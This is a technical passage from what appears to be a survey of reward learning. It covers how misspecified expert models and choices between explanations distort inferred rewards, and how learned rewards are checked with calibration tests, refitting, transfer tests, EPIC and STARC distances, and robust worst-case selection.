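A wrong temperature does limited harm, because it multiplies the whole reward by a constant and leaves the best policies unchanged. Other errors, such as a wrong discount rate, change the relative sizes of the rewards. Suppose the learner knows that walking earns 0 and leads one step later to the glass, which earns 10, and observes log-odds of 3 for walking over handing over the plastic cup at λ = 1. With the correct discount rate of 0.9, the cup's reward is 9 − 3 = 6. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.5 gets 5 − 3 = 2. If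 someone then moves the cupboard so that the glass arrives after six steps, its discounted reward is 5.3. The robot should hand over the plastic cup, but a robot using the learned reward of 2 fetches the glass.

Lapses also distort the estimated reward, as they do with comparisons. Suppose an expert with two actions and a temperature of 0.1 acts at random 1% of the time. A learner that ignores these lapses estimates a difference in reward between the actions of 0.53, whether the true difference is 1 or 2.

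Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a known policy determines the reward up to shaping because of the particular bonus in the entropy-regularised model. With other bonuses, the policy may not determine the reward. For example, under the sparse Tsallis entropy with two actions, the better action has probability ½ + g/(2λ), up to a maximum of 1, where g is the gap in value and λ is the temperature. At λ = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives 75%, and every gap of 1 or more gives 100%. This expert becomes fully deterministic at a positive temperature, and even unlimited demonstrations can't distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 5. Rolland and colleagues state that their results extend to any strongly convex substitute for entropy. The two claims are compatible if that extension covers only policies that give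 every action a positive probability.

Rules that limit the expert's choices have a similar effect. Suppose a fast route is better than a slow one by 3, and a safety rule allows the fast route on at most half of all trips. At λ = 1, an unrestricted expert would take the fast route 95% of the time, but this one takes it 50% of the time. A learner that isn't given the rule infers that the routes are equally good. If the limit later rises to 80%, the expert will take the fast route on 80% of trips, while the learned reward still predicts 50%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that transferring a reward to arbitrary new transitions and rules requires recovering it up to a constant.

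In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate examine mistakes in the model of the expert in general. They conclude that even mild ones can cause very large errors in the recovered reward.

### Why simplicity does not separate reward from rationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour isn't enough to separate an expert's reward from the expert's way of choosing, even with a preference for simple explanations. Their argument applies to the obvious response, which is to infer both together.

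The usual explanation of the expert's behaviour in the drinks task is a noisy preference for high rewards, with 6 for the cup, 10 for the glass and 0 for the other actions. A noisy preference for low rewards, with −6 for the cup and −10 for the glass, predicts exactly the same behaviour. So does a fixed habit of choosing actions with the expert's probabilities and a reward of zero for everything.

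The explanation that an expert seeks low values of −r is almost as simple as the explanation that the expert seeks high values of r, since it adds only two minus signs. The explanation that the expert acts from habit has nearly the same length, because a short program can list what the expert does in every state by running the explanation based on high values of r and recording the result. Observing the expert in more environments doesn't help distinguish the first two explanations, because someone who seeks low values of −r behaves the same way in every environment as someone who seeks high values of r.

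The choice between these explanations does not affect predictions of the expert's behaviour, but it matters for a robot that has to act on the reward. A robot maximising the original rewards fetches the glass, while one maximising the reversed rewards walks to the cupboard and breaks the glass.

One reply is that we don't have to consider every conceivable way of choosing. Zhu and colleagues recover a temperature together with each reward and require the temperature to be positive, which excludes the reversed explanation. This assumption is reasonable for storks, but it doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for assumptions of this kind while arguing that a preference for simplicity can't replace them.

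*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a learner on behaviour for which the rewards are already known. If people who are trying to win a game make a certain mistake, the learner can allow for the same mistake elsewhere. But someone has to know the rewards in the training tasks, and that knowledge can't come from behaviour alone. A learner could also ask the expert directly whether a broken glass is a good result. The answer rules out the reversed explanation, in which the expert acts against its own preferences, only if the learner assumes that people usually answer such questions truthfully.

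## Testing whether a learned reward is the right one

Every fitting method returns a reward, even when the data don't determine one. Someone who receives rewards of 0, 1 and 6 for A, B and C can't tell from the numbers alone whether the 6 came from the labeller's answers or the learner's settings. Three checks help, in rough order of effort: counting the rare answers, refitting the reward in other ways, and trying it on questions or tasks unlike those in the training data.

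### Counting the rare answers

The first check compares predicted and observed frequencies on held-out questions that labellers have answered repeatedly. Predictions above 0.99 need the most attention because they distinguish large reward gaps from one another. If C's reward exceeds B's by 5, B should win 6.7 times in 1,000. If the gap is 8, B should win 0.3 times in 1,000. A single group for all predictions above 0.99 would mix these two cases, so it is better to split it, for example at 0.999.

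Suppose a learner has twenty answers comparing C with B, all favoring C, and uses one of the earlier remedies to get a finite gap. It then collects 1,000 new answers, and B wins 7 of them.

| Remedy | Fitted gap | Predicted wins for B in 1,000 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label smoothing to 0.95 | 2.9 | 52 | fails |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 3.4 | 32 | fails |
| Early stopping, 100 steps | 4.6 | 10 | passes |
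| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 5.2 | 5.5 | passes |
| Rewards between 0 and 6 | 6 | 2.5 | fails narrowly |
| Early stopping, 10,000 steps | 9.2 | 0.1 | fails |

At 95% confidence, 7 wins in 1,000 are compatible with any gap from about 4.2 to 5.9. The two fits that pass did so by luck, since nothing in the original twenty answers favoured their settings. The learner should therefore refit the reward to all 1,020 answers instead of keeping either setting.

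With only 100 new answers, B would probably win none, and even the gap of 9.2 would pass the test. If no pair has enough answers, the learner can pool pairs by adding up the predicted chances of the unlikely answer. If these chances add up to 10 over 5,000 questions but the unlikely answer occurs 40 times, either the reward gaps are too large or the labellers sometimes answer at random. If labellers answer at random 1% of the time, the share of unlikely answers stays above 0.5% however large the predicted gap. If the reward gaps are too large, the share keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, but more slowly than predicted.

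Real reward models can fail this check badly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) examines a standard Bradley-Terry model built on Llama 3.1 8B. When the model ranked a test pair wrongly, the average gap in reward was 3.8, and the largest gaps were about 20. Under the logistic model, a gap of 20 gives the observed answer a probability of about 1 in 500 million. A model trained on graded answers made 35% fewer errors, with an average gap of 0.5 and none above 2.5. The raw gaps exaggerate the improvement if the second model's rewards are on a smaller scale.

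Passing shows that the answer probabilities are about right for the questions tested, but it doesn't confirm the decoder.

### Refitting with other methods

The second check refits the reward to the same answers with a different decoder, penalty or random seed. It compares the ratio of two reward gaps, because different decoders use different units. The next table applies this check to unlimited answers comparing B with A and C with B, using the fitted values from earlier sections. The last column gives the chance of C at which a gamble between C and A is worth the same as B.

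| Fit | Gap between B and A | Gap between C and B | Ratio | Break-even chance of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Probit | 0.62 | 2.47 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| Logistic, 1% lapse rate | 1.01 | 6.37 | 6.3 | 0.14 |
| Logistic, penalty with λ = 0.01 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.23 |
| Logistic, smoothing to 0.95 | 0.89 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.24 |

All five fits give the same order, but the ratio ranges from 3.2 to 6.3, so the method determined its exact value. The learner can still rely on what the fits share. For example, they all rank an even chance of A or C above B, and B above a gamble with a 10% chance of C.

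The first check rules out the last two fits, which predict that B beats C 39 and 56 times in 1,000 instead of 7. The other three match the answers exactly, so telling them apart requires the earlier test with comparisons of C and A.

Changing the random seed changes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. If A, B and C each have their own free reward and the log-loss has a finite minimum, the seed makes no difference once training has converged. In a neural network, the seed matters most for items whose rewards the data barely constrain, such as an item D that appears in no comparison.

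If a ratio of reward gaps changes between refits, the method determined it rather than the data. Getting the same ratio every time doesn't rule this out. For example, with one comparison per pair and no contradictions, gradient descent tends towards equal spacing from any seed, so every refit would give a ratio of 1 even when the true ratio is 5.

### Trying the reward on something new

The third check uses the reward to predict answers or behaviour in situations the training data did not cover. One option is to ask about a gamble that the remaining rewards value differently. With a noisy labeller, the most useful gamble may be one where these rewards rank the options the same way but predict different choice rates. For example, the logistic rewards predict that the labeller will choose an even chance of A or C over B 88% of the time, and the probit rewards predict 82%. About 400 answers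 to this question would distinguish the logistic from the probit rewards as well as 8,000 comparisons of C with A, provided the labeller values gambles at their expected reward and makes errors about them at the usual rate.

Another option is to have people compare items that the training comparisons don't connect. Low connectivity can help locate these items. In the earlier example, where poems and programs were compared separately, a reward model's preference for a certain poem over a certain program is pure extrapolation. If the model predicts that the poem wins 90% of the time but people split evenly, the reward gaps within each group may still be right. In that case, only the constant offset between the groups needs correcting. About 400 answers to cross-group questions on which people split almost evenly would measure it with a standard error of 0.1.

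The most resource-intensive option is to train a policy on the learned reward in a new environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why success in the original environment isn't enough. In the running example, an agent with learned rewards of 5, 0 and 6 for A, B and C correctly chooses C, but if C becomes unavailable, it chooses A, the worst outcome.

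Even retraining in the same environment can expose a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations, on the task of moving a point around a wall to a goal. The policy learned alongside one reward had a return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward got −27.3. The reward was apparently reasonable only along the routes the first policy took. Training on a reward learned from comparisons gave much better returns of −5.6 in the original maze and −5.0 after the researchers moved the wall.

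This kind of test can fail either because the learned reward is wrong or because the training algorithm failed to optimise a good reward. In a simulation, one can run the same algorithm on the true reward to find out which. Success shows only that the learned reward leads to a good policy in the environment tested.

### Measuring the distance to a known reward

In a simulation, the researcher can also compare the learned reward directly with the true one. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because rewards with very different values can lead to the same choices. For example, rewards of 10, 12 and 22 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 6.

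Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which takes two steps. The first removes shaping by replacing each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state, drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the change cancels. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

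√((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It is designed to be unaffected by shaping, constants and positive scaling, but it does reflect differences that only matter in other environments. For example, two rewards for a small grid have an EPIC distance of 0.27 even though they have the same best policy when every move succeeds. Their best policies differ if the agent sometimes slips, because it should then keep away from a cliff that carries a penalty.

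The guarantee concerns the best policy for the learned reward. The true return it loses, compared with the best policy for the true reward R, is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards and K measures how well the chosen transitions cover the ones that the two policies use. The bound holds whatever the environment's transitions, but it can be very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 400. If γ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 20, and the bound is below 20 only if D is below about 0.0003.

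Coverage matters in practice too. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that equals the true one except near a remote spot in the maze, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on a randomly moving agent's transitions, lower than for any of the learned rewards, but a policy trained on it had a return of −30.4. Adding an expert's transitions to the random ones raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture included some transitions that reached the remote spot.

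Very broad coverage causes a different problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for a known environment. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) first removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, then divides each reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are. One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy π, compute its value V^π under the reward, and set

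c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s).

The adjusted reward is the advantage of each action over π. In the drinks task, if π chooses at random, the cupboard has a value of 5 and the start has a value of 5.25. The adjusted rewards are 0.75 for the plastic cup, −0.75 for walking, 5 for fetching the glass and −5 for breaking it. The shaped version of the task has the same four adjusted rewards, so its distance from the original is 0.

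The inverse reinforcement learning rule that maximises the expert's lead gave −10 for the cup, 10 for walking, 10 for fetching the glass and −10 for breaking it. The best policy under this reward is correct, but half the Euclidean distance between the standardised rewards is 0.45. The learned reward ranks walking over and breaking the glass above handing over the cup, a mistake that loses 6 out of a total range of returns of 9. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes a distance near 0.5 as typical of unrelated rewards, but the exact value for perpendicular rewards is 0.71 with Euclidean distance, the same as for EPIC.

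A STARC distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues also prove an upper and a lower bound on regret. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. The true return lost is at most

U × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × distance,

and for some pair of policies it is at least L times the same product. The constants U and L are positive and don't depend on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. The theorem doesn't give a universal threshold for "small", however, because U and L can differ between environments.

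EPIC has no such lower bound, and no distance that covers every environment can have one. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, every policy gets the same return, so errors in the reward don't matter. Skalse and colleagues add that EPIC's upper bound grows with the size of the rewards instead of the range of achievable returns, so a policy could lose nearly all of that range without violating the bound.

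A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the distances estimated from samples were much too large. The estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct value is 0. The estimates still put the four test rewards in the expected order.

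Without a known reward, these distances can still compare learned rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting larger groups more. Agreement within a group is only reassuring if the methods have different biases.

### Why pairwise accuracy can't detect wrong gaps

The usual score for a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better item gets the higher reward. It depends only on how the rewards order the items. In the table, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 6. The third column shows the result of the second distance step, with no shaping to remove.

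| Learned rewards | Pairwise accuracy | Distance from the truth | Choice between B and an even chance of A or C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 12, 22 | 100% | 0 | gamble (correct) |
| 0, 0.62, 3.09 | 100% | 0.02 | gamble (correct) |
| 0, 3, 6 | 100% | 0.18 | indifferent |
| 0, 5, 6 | 100% | 0.36 | B (wrong) |
| 5, 0, 6 | 67% | 0.50 | gamble (correct) |

A reward can score perfectly on the test pairs and still lead to the wrong choice, while the least accurate reward happens to lead to the right one. No number of extra test pairs would distinguish the first four rows.

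*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends an order-based measure, arguing that if people only ever compare pairs, it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists beyond the order. The paper is about picking the best of N replies, where order is what matters. But if a labeller also chooses between gambles, those choices give the ratios of differences in reward a meaning that doesn't depend on any model of errors.

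Evidence on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well reward models pick the best of N replies, but the results of policy training also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", and claims that its own scores track policy quality better than other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts was only weakly correlated with the performance of the trained policies, while a score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

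Part of the explanation is that training speed depends on the gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is over the replies that the starting policy produces. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one can do better. The same reward can also suit one policy and not another. With rewards of 0, 1 and 6, the variance is 0.25 for a policy that produces A and B equally often and 6.25 for one that produces B and C.

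Some errors in a learned reward even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which replies gain probability during training. In the simplest case, the push on a reply is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy produces A half the time, B 49% of the time and C 1% of the time, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 6. The average reward is 0.55, so the push is 0.49 × 0.45 = 0.22 on B and 0.01 × 5.45 = 0.05 on C. The policy initially moves mostly towards B, the mediocre reply. If the learned reward wrongly gives B a 0, the push on B becomes slightly negative and the push on C is 0.06, so the policy moves towards C, the best reply.

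Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually correlated better with the trained model's performance than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. Because a wrong reward may train a better policy than the true one, a policy that performs well is not proof that the learned reward is correct.

A test can also be too weak if it only measures whether the learned reward identifies the best choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who infers rewards from someone who is still learning what they like. If the person's average regret shrinks to zero, the observer can do well on such a test by always reporting a reward for the person's last action and none for the others, although this report contains no information about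 the gaps between rewards. They prove that, under the same assumption, no method can guarantee that the average error in the rewards themselves shrinks. A guarantee is possible if the person's choices approach the logistic pattern with a known β and the observer knows the sum of the rewards.

### Choosing well when several rewards remain

If several rewards pass every check that the learner can afford, most methods simply use whichever one the fitting procedure returned. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the output x with the smallest worst-case loss over all the remaining rewards:

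x* = the x that minimises max over r of L(r, x).

The output x can be a policy, a prediction or a reward, and L(r, x) is the loss from using x if r is the true reward. The worst-case loss of x* measures how uninformative the feedback is for this use.

In the refitting example, three decoders remained, with ratios of 4.0, 5.0 and 6.3. If the task is to report the ratio, the robust answer is the midpoint, 5.15, because it is wrong by at most 1.15, while picking one of the three could be wrong by as much as 2.3. The midpoint matches none of the three decoders, and Lazzati and Metelli show that a robust reward can also lie outside the compatible set.

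This approach can also show that an ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the feedback is compatible with two rewards. One assigns 1 to the first action and 0 to the second, and the other assigns them 0.9 and 1. The best action differs between them, so the feedback fails the earlier test of whether all compatible rewards give the same result. But always taking the first action loses at most 0.1 under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the actions equally, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action about 91% of the time and limits the loss to about 0.09.

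Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It accepts error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies, and demonstrations by experts who are within a stated distance of optimal. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return that any compatible reward allows, then reports the midpoint. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most ε above the best achievable worst case. The number of trajectories it needs from each policy is at most on the order of

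|S||A| H⁵ log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²),

ignoring logarithmic factors, for |S| states, |A| actions and H steps. It needs more data to learn the environments of the demonstrations. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of feedback with a margin of at least ξ, which excludes experts who are supposed to be perfectly optimal. More data reduces ε but not the worst-case loss that comes from the ambiguity itself.

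In a five-step driving example, a person values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the algorithm estimates how much more the person likes always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible values ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm output the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy the person preferred.

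A learner that minimizes its worst-case loss can be too cautious. Suppose A and C have rewards of 0 and 6, and the learner is 99% sure that B's reward is 1 but can't rule out 5.9. It must choose between B and a gamble that gives C with 40% probability and A otherwise, so the gamble is worth 2.4. Choosing the gamble could lose as much as 3.5 relative to B, while choosing B could lose at most 1.4 relative to the gamble. The learner therefore chooses B, even though the gamble is better by about 1.35 on average.

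A Bayesian learner would minimise the average loss and take the gamble. Lazzati and Metelli reply that in their setting the learner knows only which rewards are compatible, not how likely each one is. With near-deterministic answers, those probabilities would depend heavily on the prior, as they did for the twenty unanimous answers about C and B. The robust choice needs no prior, but it depends just as heavily on which rewards are in the set. If the learner treats answers as error-free, a single mistaken answer can remove the true reward from the set, and the guarantee no longer applies.
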